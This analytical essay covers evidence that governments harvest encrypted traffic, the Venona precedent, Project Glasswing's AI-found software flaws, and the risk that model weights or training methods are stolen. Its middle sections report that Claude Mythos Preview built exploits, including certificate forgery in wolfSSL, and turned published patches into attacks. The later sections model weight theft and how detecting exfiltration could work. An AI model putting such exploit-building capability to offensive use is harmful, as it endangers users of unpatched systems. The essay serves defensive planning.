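There is good evidence that governments intercept internet traffic on a large scale. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe Tempora, a British programme that tapped fibre-optic cables and kept most content for only about three days. In the United States, a 2011 opinion of the FISC, the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance, records the government's admission that the NSA's collection from internet cables was acquiring whole "transactions", which could include data unrelated to its target. Russia's Yarovaya laws make internet providers store their users' traffic, which moves much of the cost from the state to the companies.

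The rules for keeping encrypted material are also public, at least in the United States. Agencies can generally keep messages to or from Americans that they intercept for foreign intelligence for up to five years, but a statute passed by Congress, available on GovInfo, lets them keep a message longer if it is "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". An earlier set of NSA procedures, declassified in 2013, let the agency keep encrypted messages collected under Section 702, a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) retain a general five-year limit for data collected under Section 702.

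Just Security's *The Latest Rules on How Long NSA Can Keep Americans’ Encrypted Data* concludes that the older rules were written to let the NSA collect a broad class of encrypted data, whether or not it was already doing so. The article suggests that this class could be all encrypted emails of a certain kind, because the agency cannot search their contents for a target's address. That inference goes a little too far, since the sender's and recipient's addresses usually remain readable. US officials have also insisted that Section 702 collection is targeted. Still, encryption is a legal reason to keep a message for longer, and at least one agency has very likely kept messages on that basis.

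Officials have been less definite about foreign adversaries. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and NIST warned in joint guidance in August 2023 that adversaries "may be" conducting harvest now, decrypt later operations, and attributes the cautious wording to the sensitivity of intelligence. That is possible, but officials who only thought harvesting was likely could have used the same wording. The NSA has said more firmly that adversaries are already storing traffic. This is stronger evidence because the agency may know of cases it cannot discuss, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

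Other evidence comes from incidents in which somebody could have recorded traffic. In June 2019, a Swiss data-centre company caused more than 70,000 internet routes, including those of large European mobile networks, to pass through China Telecom for over two hours. In April 2020, the Russian company Rostelecom announced routes for more than 8,000 blocks of addresses belonging to companies such as Google and Amazon, and traffic passed through Russia for about an hour. Mothukuri and Parizi consider both incidents consistent with harvesting but acknowledge that configuration errors can cause such leaks.

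Neither is good evidence of a plan to store traffic. Network operators around the world can see a diversion of this size, and it yields an hour or two of data. A cable tap is harder to detect and can run for years. Better candidates for such a plan are the 2016 diversions that repeatedly sent traffic from Canada to South Korea through China. But Yuval Shavitt, who studies such diversions at Tel Aviv University, told Tech Monitor that finding out their purpose is "beyond our ability to investigate".

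The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which US officials attribute to China, support a similar inference. The hackers broke into several American telephone companies, took call records and reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Someone with that much access may also be able to copy encrypted traffic. However, the hackers reportedly took mostly information they could use straight away, so the case is evidence that they had access, not that they stored traffic to decrypt later.

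No public source shows a government storing a particular collection of internet traffic in order to decrypt it with a quantum computer. There is also no public figure for the size of any such archive or the share of it that includes complete opening messages. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence against harvesting, because the victim of a passive tap doesn't notice it and the agency responsible has good reason to keep it secret. Given the known access and the low cost of storing selected traffic, it seems likely that at least one state keeps encrypted traffic from valuable targets, but very unlikely that anyone keeps most of the world's traffic.

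### A precedent from the 1940s

Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented the Diffie–Hellman exchange, says in *PQC in Context* (2026) that harvesting is "hardly new" and gives the Venona project as an example. *Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL) Risk*, an article on a specialist website, reports that he has also spoken of "vast tape libraries at NSA" that go back decades. Diffie is an informed outsider, and the NSA has not published an inventory.

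During the Second World War, the United States collected thousands of encrypted Soviet telegrams that it could not read. The Soviets used one-time pads, pages of random numbers that they added to each message. This method is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice, but in 1942 Soviet printers produced thousands of duplicate pages. American codebreakers started work on the telegrams in 1943, found signs of the duplicates and began to read messages about espionage in 1946. By the time the project ended in 1980, they had read about 3,000 messages in whole or in part. Their work led to the identification in 1949 of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union during the war.

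Venona is good evidence that a government will store messages it cannot read and keep working on them for decades. It also shows that reading messages several years old can do serious damage.

The comparison has limits. Diplomatic telegrams were few enough to keep on paper, and a large share came from people worth spying on, whereas most internet traffic is of no interest to an intelligence agency. The Soviets also made a mistake that exposed only some of their messages. A CRQC could decrypt any classical session that had been recorded in full, even if the people communicating had used the encryption correctly.

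The Americans did not know whether or how the telegrams would become readable. An attacker today knows which algorithm to run and roughly how large a machine it needs. That makes the case for storing selected traffic stronger than it was in 1943, but the attacker still has to pay for storage without knowing when Q-day will come.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

Many secrets lose their value before anyone could decrypt them. A company's quarterly results become public, and a stolen card number stops working when the bank replaces the card. Some traffic is therefore less urgent to protect, but not the classified messages and medical records that Blanco-Romero and colleagues expect to remain sensitive for 25 years or more. A well-funded attacker may also keep traffic of uncertain value in case some of it turns out to matter.

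In early 2023, the cryptographer Ross Anderson raised a more serious doubt in Tech Monitor. He accepted that harvesting was plausible and mentioned Venona himself, but he was convinced that Western, Russian and Chinese agencies were much more interested in exploiting existing flaws in telephone networks. An agency that breaks into a phone or a server can read the data now, without storing it for ten years or building a quantum computer. The public evidence on Salt Typhoon fits his view fairly well.

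But an agency can both break into computers and record traffic. A break-in risks discovery and may come after the owner has deleted the messages. A cable tap can copy them as they pass, without touching the owner's machines. The choice probably depends on the target. A careless company will lose its data to an ordinary thief first, while a well-defended ministry's traffic may be easier to record than its computers are to break into.

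Shaw's method can test when the quantum risk is larger than the risk of ordinary theft. Each type of data has a threshold for the annual chance of ordinary theft, above which theft is expected to do more harm than another year of recorded traffic. This threshold does not depend on how much the data is worth. In the clinic example from the previous section, it is a little below 3% a year. A clinic with old software and weak passwords could easily exceed that, so it should probably fix those first if the work takes about as long as migrating.

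Across Shaw's four example systems, the quantum risk exceeded the risk of ordinary theft for only six of 35 types of data. Four of the six were in the national identity platform, where some data has to stay secret for 50 years. For the packets from its enrolment centres, he put the cost of delay at about $800,000 a year from recorded traffic and $10,000 from ordinary theft. Shaw assumed the inputs to these estimates, so the exact count means little, but it seems right that HNDL is a serious problem for a minority of data and a minor one for most of the rest.

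Some of the people warning about these attacks also sell protection against them. Andersen Cheng, who says he coined the phrase "harvest now, decrypt later", founded a company that sells quantum-safe encryption. He told Tech Monitor that the heads of several Western intelligence agencies had warned that such attacks were already happening, but conceded that he could not definitively identify one. Skip Sanzeri, who founded another such company, went further and said public-key encryption was "done", citing another firm's claim that a specialised non-quantum chip could break 2048-bit RSA. More than three years later, nobody has publicly demonstrated such a break.

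These companies' interests are a reason to ignore their unsupported claims, but much of the case does not depend on them. Robert Hannigan, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ who now chairs a security company, told Tech Monitor that stolen data would not be labelled as taken for later decryption. He still considered harvesting "a sensible working assumption". The US government also plans to spend billions of dollars protecting its own systems. This spending doesn't prove that anyone is harvesting, since a merely plausible risk can be enough to justify it.

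Policymakers who wait for proof of the threat will probably act too late. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers often pay for security only after an incident, MeriTalk reports. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said. The first public incident might be the release of decrypted messages recorded many years earlier. By then it would be too late to protect anything recorded in the years between.

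### What can still be done about data already taken

An organisation cannot retrieve traffic that an attacker has already recorded, but it can sometimes make the contents less useful. Passwords, access tokens and other credentials are the easiest case, because an attacker gains nothing from a password that no longer works. The organisation should upgrade the connection before replacing the credentials that have crossed it. If an administrator changes a password while the connection still uses classical key establishment, an attacker can record the new one too.

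The same reasoning applies to other information that loses its value when somebody acts on it. An emailed report of a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once everyone affected has installed the fix. A company worried that a competitor will read a design in recorded traffic can apply for a patent first, if it is willing to make the design public.

Some information, such as a person's medical history or face, cannot be changed, so the only option is to limit the harm of disclosure. A bank might stop accepting a face scan as sufficient proof of identity. An intelligence service can move people whose names appear in old messages. The Soviet Union could not get its telegrams back after its agent Kim Philby learned of Venona, but his warning helped another agent, Donald Maclean, escape to Moscow in 1951 before British officials could question him.

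These measures cost money and may be unnecessary if nobody recorded the traffic. It makes sense to start with the few disclosures that would do lasting damage, and to prepare for them as an organisation would for an ordinary data breach.

Every classical connection can still add to an attacker's archive, so the most useful step is to migrate key establishment for long-lived data. Where that will take years, server owners can switch off RSA key transport and early data now. They can also require a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange whenever a visitor resumes a session, so that breaking one session doesn't expose the next.

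For a small number of very sensitive files, two organisations can exchange an AES key in person and encrypt each file before sending it. Someone who recorded the connection and later broke its key exchange would find only files still encrypted with AES. This would be impractical for a public website, but it could work for a hospital that sends genetic data to the same laboratory every week. The hospital can also leave out names and records that the laboratory does not need.

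## How much can be hardened during an AI lead of months

Unlike recorded traffic, a software flaw can be fixed any time before an attacker uses it. A lead of a few months in AI is therefore useful if defenders can finish enough repairs before it ends. Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt so far to use a lead this way.

### Who got the model first

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own systems and on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Many partners' head start began several weeks before the announcement, when they received the model.

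Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. On 6 October it opened a broader programme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into it. Security teams can apply for access.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) accepts that Anthropic is trying to act responsibly, but objects that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community and that a private company is deciding which infrastructure gets defended first. If the company misses a flaw in a hospital's software, the patients suffer the consequences without having had a say. The October programme addresses part of this objection, but it came six months into the lead.

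Governments can also change who has access. The Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide in June and lifted its restrictions at the end of the month, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). If the ban covered Glasswing's partners, they lost part of their lead.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that would let someone without a quantum computer forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers of wolfSSL have since released a fix. But the manufacturer of any home router that contains the library still has to add the fix to the router's software, test it and send it out, and the owner may then have to install it.

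Reports also take time to reach maintainers. In most of the early cases that Anthropic rated serious, one of six outside security firms reproduced the flaw, judged its severity and wrote a report. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, without this check.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures for reports and fixes.

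| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixes released by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes installed by users | No count | No count |

The May figure for candidates covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figure includes other Claude models. By November, maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed.

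In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and the people doing the work were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, because more than five months have passed since 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by that date, they would cover only 39% of those flaws. The true share could be somewhat different, because Anthropic may still miss some fixes and has removed duplicate reports from its totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

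The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. It calls human review the bottleneck. More reviewers would help only to a limited extent, because some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

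Between May and November, maintainers released about 100 fixes a month. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. The security company VulnCheck found a similar bottleneck five months into the project, when only 9.8% of findings had reached a maintainer.

Organisations that repair their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to these companies controlling the code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

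In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the May data "fishy" because almost nothing had been patched and Anthropic withheld the details. Overloaded maintainers could explain the lack of patches, and publishing details before a fix exists would help attackers. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later check that it did not change the details. Until the details are released, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's count of the undisclosed flaws.

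The stages of this work resemble those of the cryptographic migration, but the delays fall in different places.

| Stage | Post-quantum migration | Flaws found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what needs repair | Vulnerable methods known since 1994; many inventories still incomplete | Tens of thousands of candidates in a year |
| Producing a fix | Eight years from call to standards | About two weeks on average for a serious flaw |
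| Releasing it | Three standards in August 2024, then updates to software libraries | 629 open-source fixes by November 2026 |
| Installing it | 18% of Cloudflare's origin servers by December 2026; US federal target of 2035 | No published count |

The two-week average comes from the May update, when most of the reported flaws still had no fix. If the average covers only completed fixes, it leaves out the slow ones and is too low for the reported flaws as a whole.

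### How long the lead lasts

Attackers need only a model about as good as Mythos. They may catch up in finding flaws before they catch up in exploiting them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines the two skills separately.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index to measure skill at building attacks. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A model on that trend would reach the same score around November 2026.

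The lead in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence gives him some support, but it also indicates that the model brought a large advance in exploiting flaws.

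Defenders could therefore do part of the work without special access. In April, Anthropic's security researchers advised them to start with public models, according to excerpts that skybrian (2026) posted in *Claude Mythos preview*. Using the older Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. An organisation that waited for access to Mythos would have wasted some of the time available.

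On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. If the models were equivalent, Anthropic's lead may have been short. But OpenAI also planned to restrict access to its model, so defenders could still be ahead of attackers.

Open-weight models are more likely to end that advantage, because their developers publish the weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Published estimates of how far these models lag vary widely. Robert Campbell's preprint *Mythos-Class Frontier Models as System-Level Disruptors in Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of three months on average and 5 to 22 months on some tests. Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) puts the usual lag at about eight months.

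Neither figure measures attack-building specifically. If open-weight models kept their usual pace while Mythos jumped seven months ahead of trend, the gap for that skill could be 10 to 15 months, which is the usual lag plus seven months. This is an inference from separate estimates, and a new training method could make it wrong.

Some attackers may not need to wait for a public model. The security consultant Marin Ivezic thinks Glasswing's head start is "measured in months", but he advises assuming that state intelligence services already have comparable tools or will have them soon. He gives no direct evidence that any of them already have them (Ivezic (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and the End of a Twenty-Year Cybersecurity Equilibrium*). Theft of the model weights could also end the lead without warning.

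The evidence does not support a single figure, but leads of four and eight months are reasonable to test if they are not treated as forecasts.

### A calculation with fast and slow systems

Suppose that 70% of exposed systems have a median fix time of two months and the other 30% have a median of 24 months. Two months is roughly Anthropic's two-week average for writing a serious fix plus the 45 days that the usual disclosure rules allow for installing it. The 24-month figure represents equipment that owners can update only during planned maintenance. Both times and the 70–30 split are assumptions.

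Suppose also that each group follows exponential decay, so its owners repair half of the remaining systems in each median period. After t months, the share protected is

0.7 × (1 − 2^(−t/2)) + 0.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/24))

A four-month lead spans two median periods for the fast group, so three quarters of that group is protected, or 52.5% of all systems. Only 11% of the slow group is protected, which adds about 3 percentage points for a total of 56%. An eight-month lead protects 94% of the fast group and 21% of the slow group, or 72% of all systems.

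Doubling the lead therefore gains 16 percentage points, but 13 of them come from systems that owners would have repaired fairly soon anyway. A 15-month lead is enough to protect only 80% of systems. Protecting 90% takes 38 months, because by then nearly all the unprotected systems are in the slow group.

Defenders could instead try to shorten the slow group's fix time. The table compares the two approaches. Its last column adds up how long systems stay unprotected after the lead ends, so ten systems that are each unprotected for six months count as 60 system-months.

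| Lead | Slow group's median fix time | Protected when the lead ends | Later exposure per 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 months | 56% | 976 system-months |
| 8 months | 24 months | 72% | 837 system-months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 59% | 463 system-months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 77% | 340 system-months |

Doubling the lead from four to eight months protects many more systems by the time the lead ends, but cuts later exposure by only 14%. Halving the slow group's fix time cuts later exposure by 53%, though it barely changes the share of systems protected when the lead ends.

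The longer lead helps more if attackers strike everything as soon as they have the AI model, while faster repairs to the slow group help more if attacks continue for years. The mathematical model also counts every system equally, although an unprotected water plant may matter more than many office computers.

Lengthening the lead and shortening the slow group's fix time also depend on different people. AI developers can lengthen the lead by restricting access to their models, as long as rivals don't catch up and thieves don't steal the models. Shortening the slow group's fix time takes money and staff at utilities, hospitals and equipment makers. Faster fixes can also help when the next model arrives, whereas a longer lead helps only once.

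The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that repairs begin on the first day of the lead. If finding, checking and reporting the flaws takes two months, a four-month lead leaves two months for repairs and protects 37% of systems instead of 56%. Glasswing's queues suggest that this delay can be long.

### Where the cryptographic record helps

The migration to post-quantum cryptography gives good reason to expect the pattern in this model. Defaults set centrally protected most browser connections while servers lagged. Software fixes divide in much the same way, since Mozilla can update Firefox itself but a fix to wolfSSL has to pass through many manufacturers.

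Old equipment also determines when the work finishes in both cases. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank expects county water utilities, regional hospitals and small electric cooperatives to stay unpatched for years, even if the largest companies use the model well. He doesn't measure how long these repairs take, but his expectation is consistent with the history of cryptographic migrations.

The post-quantum migration could not be finished without a few standards that everyone could use. In software, by contrast, almost every flaw needs its own patch, and Anthropic alone has reported flaws to 680 open-source projects. Each patch helps without the others, so useful work can begin on the first day, but installing one new library cannot complete the job.

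Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed and then attack systems that have not installed the update. In the excerpts that skybrian posted, Anthropic's researchers say that turning a patch into an attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks per flaw. Mythos Preview did it without human help, working from the flaw's public identifier and the published code change. Once attackers have a similar model, a patch could make people who are slow to install it less safe for a while, even as it protects those who install it quickly. Publishing ML-KEM created no comparable danger for people still using RSA.

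Blank, an entrepreneur, draws another contrast with Q-day. He says security experts prepared for a quantum computer as a one-time shock that society would absorb, whereas AI attacks will keep improving. He assumes that the side that adopts AI faster gains an advantage that doubles every four months. A response that is just adequate today would then be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two.

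Those numbers are much less certain than the general point. A model that scores twice as well on a test does not necessarily find twice as many flaws or cause twice as much damage. Judging by curl, carefully checked code can also run short of flaws that current models can find. Q-day may be less sudden than Blank's contrast implies, since the first capable quantum computer might need months to break each key.

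Still, repeated advances would be a serious problem for slow systems. Suppose a new model exposes another batch of flaws every eight months, and owners install the fixes for each batch separately. In the long run, a system with a median installation time of 24 months would, on average, lack the fixes from nearly four batches at the end of each lead. With a 12-month median, it would lack fewer than two. Updates that include all earlier fixes would lower both figures, but owners would still have to install them.

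AI can also help defenders by writing patches, testing them and sorting urgent flaws from minor ones, whereas a CRQC can break old cryptography but can't install its replacement. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms one of its main practical benefits, because people waste less time checking its findings. Anthropic's researchers expect defence to win in the long run but think the transition will be difficult. That seems plausible for software with active maintainers, but much less certain for devices whose manufacturers have gone out of business.

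### Whether AI could speed up the cryptographic migration

Campbell argues that models like Mythos could also shorten the migration to post-quantum cryptography. He suggests the most exposed systems could migrate in two to four years, compared with usual estimates of five to ten years for small organisations and 12 to 15 or more for large ones. The estimates are not directly comparable, because the longer ones cover everything an organisation has to migrate.

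Campbell argues that specialists now find the old cryptography, trace which programs depend on it, redesign the connections and then change the code. They work largely in that order because the same few people do much of the work. An AI model could read hundreds of codebases in days instead of months, so several of these jobs could run at once. Campbell accepts that AI will not remove the wait for official approvals, suppliers or new hardware. He calls his range a projection, and nobody has yet completed a large migration with such a model.

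Ivezic, in *How Much Can AI Help With PQC Migration?*, replies that saving effort is different from saving time. He gives these estimates for a large organisation, with some phases overlapping:

| Phase | Time |
|---|---|
| Winning approval and a budget | 3–12 months |
| Setting up the programme | 3–6 months |
| Finding the old cryptography | 12–24 months |
| Planning | 6–12 months |
| Trials on less important systems | 6–12 months |
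| Migrating thousands of systems | 3–7 years |

The search for old cryptography involves two to four months of analysis, which AI can reduce to a few weeks. But most of the search consists of getting permission to look. A payments team may refuse access during an audit, and a factory may need four months to confirm that the scanning tool won't disturb its machines. AI can also write a code change in minutes, but the organisation still has to review it, test it with outside partners and schedule its release.

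The disagreement is mainly about how much of the timetable AI can shorten. According to Ivezic, the later journal version of Campbell's paper assigns eight years to work that AI can speed up and two to everything else. If AI cut the eight years by 80%, the whole migration would take 3.6 years. Ivezic says the proportions are nearly reversed in the large programmes he has seen. If AI could speed up only two of the ten years, the same 80% cut would mean the migration took 8.4 years.

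Ivezic also objects that Campbell changes several things at once. Besides using the AI model, Campbell's faster scenario covers fewer systems and has more staff, a new management structure and more work done in parallel. Some of the time saved would therefore come from changes other than AI.

Neither Ivezic nor Campbell has measured his proportions. Ivezic relies on his own projects, and his consultancy benefits when organisations start early. Still, his account fits the evidence better for large organisations. The gaps in US agencies' inventories support it, as does Glasswing, where AI greatly sped up the search but fixes waited for people. Campbell's range seems more plausible for a company that controls both its software and the machines it runs on. Both men want organisations to start now, so their dispute is no reason to delay.

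### Using the lead

Ee and Kraprayoon warn that the time gained by restricting access to AI models is useless without a plan for using it. They compare the restrictions to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine but does not cure anyone. They propose deciding which organisations need help first, turning the models into tools those organisations can use, and sending people to install them.

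There are two sensible ways to choose whom to help. Cloud companies and security providers have many customers, so improving their tools protects many organisations quickly. The software in water, power and transport systems has fewer direct users, but the failure of these systems would do more harm. In the two-group model, helping cloud companies and security providers mostly lets the fast group fix its systems sooner, while helping infrastructure tries to shorten the slow group's fix time. This reading is an inference, since Ee and Kraprayoon do not use the model.

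A hospital cannot safely install fixes from Mythos without testing them first. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption at airports in 2024. They propose testing new tools on digital copies of real equipment before using them on working systems. UPGRADE, a US health research programme, is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, and one of its teams is building such copies.

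They also want governments to pay for engineers to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own. This addresses the problem that Glasswing leaves largely unsolved, though they do not estimate how much this would speed up repairs. Training enough people could take years, so much of the programme would have to exist before a new model arrives if it is to help during a lead of only a few months.

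Leicht and Phillips-Robins are more optimistic about software, and suggest that a few weeks might have been enough for defenders such as Mozilla, who control important programs. That may be right for writing fixes to a browser, but the open-source figures show that it applies poorly elsewhere. In the two-group model, a one-month lead protects only 21% of systems.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect biological threats to be harder to defend against. If a future model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, giving it to vaccine researchers a few weeks early would achieve little. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take a long time to prepare, and no country can protect its population as quickly as Mozilla can update a browser. They doubt that anything close to complete protection is possible.

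Work on these defences has to start before the model arrives. If a country needs two years to build a stockpile and expects an eight-month lead, it has to begin 16 months before the model exists. The cryptographic migration is a closer precedent than Glasswing, because NIST began looking for replacements long before anyone could build a CRQC. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also recommend starting early, though they do not make this comparison.

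## What theft of a model before the defences are ready would change

A thief who copies the model weights could cut short a lead of four or eight months. Such a theft can be compared with "harvest now, decrypt later" literally, if someone records encrypted weights as they cross a network and decrypts them after Q-day. The comparison can also be structural, in that a theft lets an attacker start earlier while the defenders finish on the same date as before.

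In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner, who runs the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, warns that encrypted data already in adversaries' hands is on "an even tighter clock". He also urges AI companies to secure their models, but he does not compare data theft with model theft, so both versions of the comparison are inferences.

### Recording encrypted weights

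A developer saves a trained model as a set of files and copies them to the data centres that answer users' requests. It normally encrypts the files with AES, on disk and in transit. A CRQC can't break AES, so the risk depends on how each machine gets its AES key.

| Step | Usual source of the AES key | What a CRQC could recover from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights on disk | A key service, which protects it with another symmetric key | Nothing |
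| Copying weights between data centres | Key establishment when the connection opens, or a symmetric key installed in advance | The weights, if the key establishment is classical |
| Sending the disk's key to a server | Key establishment when the connection opens | The disk's key, if the key establishment is classical, which helps only someone who also has the encrypted files |

Developers do not publish which of these connections still use classical cryptography. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were moving up the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and that critical systems would finish earlier. So some of their connections were presumably still vulnerable then.

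A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so storing a recording would cost about $24 a year at the cloud price used earlier for recorded traffic. The attacker would need to recover relatively few keys, because one connection can carry a large part of the model. Getting access to the right connection is probably much harder.

An attacker gains little from recording a model's encrypted weights if they have to wait years to decrypt them. Suppose they record the weights in 2026 and Q-day comes in 2032. According to the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, the requirement would halve nine times in six years, so matching a model that took $1 billion of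 computing to train in 2026 would take about $2 million in 2032, even if chips got no cheaper. Many organisations could by then build or download a model as capable as the stolen one.

Mosca's inequality gives the same answer. If weights keep most of their value for two years, a developer has to start protecting their transfer two years before Q-day, which is 2030 in this example. The companies' target of 2027 is comfortably earlier.

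This conclusion would change if somebody found a practical way to break today's key establishment much sooner. Few people know how significant the AI companies' secret findings are. Experts cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* read the NSA's warning as a sign that AI is increasing the risk to 256-bit elliptic curves. If someone developed a working attack on these curves in 2027, weights recorded in late 2026 would be only months old and still valuable. CBS News adds that hackers might steal any code-breaking methods the laboratories discover.

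### What keeps its value longer

Users' conversations with AI models fit the literal version of "harvest now, decrypt later" better than weights do. People ask the models about illnesses, legal disputes and their families, and some of that information stays sensitive for the rest of their lives, even after newer models are released. As with other recorded sessions, though, most of these conversations would probably stay unread for years after Q-day.

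Training methods take up much less data than a model's weights and can be more useful to a thief, because a rival who learns them can apply them to its next model. Stealing the weights gives the rival one model, though the weights may also reveal some of the methods behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, and warn that stealing them could "compress years of AI progress".

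These methods are also harder to protect, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can give one away in a conversation. The release of Anthropic's lattice results in November 2026 is a small example of how easily information can leak. Zvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a hash of the paper's title and said Anthropic had briefed him on the paper. By the next morning, about 11 hours before Anthropic announced the results, somebody had worked out the title from the hash. The title revealed what kind of problem the algorithm solved and roughly how fast, but not the algorithm itself.

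A training method from 2026 would probably be common knowledge by 2032, so theft now is a greater concern for training methods than decryption later. Passwords and access keys stop being useful even sooner if their owners change them. A report of a flaw in industrial equipment that nobody can update may stay useful to an attacker for as long as the equipment runs.

### How a theft moves the attacker's start date

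The comparison of timelines does not depend on quantum computers or encryption. Suppose that hardening takes 12 months from the day selected defenders get a model, and that equivalent models spread at month 8. Attackers then have four months to use the capability against systems that are not yet ready. Now suppose a thief steals usable weights at month 2 and needs one month to get them running. The thief can start at month 3 and has nine months before hardening is complete.

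In general, the exposure to the thief is

H − min(E, S + R)

where H is the month when hardening finishes, E is the month when equivalents spread, S is the month of the theft and R is the time the thief needs to run the model. If the result is negative, there is no exposure.

| Case | Thief can start | Exposure to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | Month 8 | 4 months |
| Theft at month 2, one month to run | Month 3 | 9 months |
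| Theft at month 5, one month to run | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Theft at month 2, four months to run | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Theft at month 7 or later | Month 8 | 4 months |

A thief who steals the model late in the lead gains little, because an equivalent model is about to arrive anyway. Delaying the thief's use of the weights by a month, for example by limiting access to advanced chips, helps as much as delaying the theft by a month. Finishing the hardening in six months would remove the exposure completely if there were no theft, but a theft at month 2 would still leave three months of exposure.

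The formula treats hardening as if it happens all at once, so the previous section's model of fast and slow systems gives a better idea of who is affected. In that model, owners have protected 48% of systems by month 3 and 72% by month 8. If exposure to the thief starts at month 3 instead of month 8, the total rises by 22%, from 837 to 1,024 system-months per 100 systems.

The slow group accounts for most of that increase, but its exposure rises by only 16%. The fast group's exposure rises more than fivefold, from 13 to 71 system-months. An early theft therefore removes much of the lead's benefit for organisations that repair their systems promptly, while slow organisations would have been exposed for a long time anyway.

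A theft can also end the hardening window early without anyone noticing, so defenders cannot safely leave important fixes until month 7, just before the window is due to end. They should repair the most dangerous flaws first, even if a different order would let them finish all the repairs slightly sooner.

### What early detection could recover

The best time to detect a theft is before the thief has a usable copy, and the size of the weights makes this easier. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying two terabytes takes almost two days, which gives the security team a chance to notice and stop it. A description of a training method is so small that the same limit would not give them time to stop the theft.

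Once the thief has the weights, detection can only help the defenders move faster or limit the damage. In the example, suppose the developer discovers the theft at month 3 and warns everyone. If the defenders then work twice as fast, they finish the remaining nine months of work in four and a half, which halves the exposure to the thief. If the warning comes at month 8, doubling the pace saves only two months, and the exposure lasts seven.

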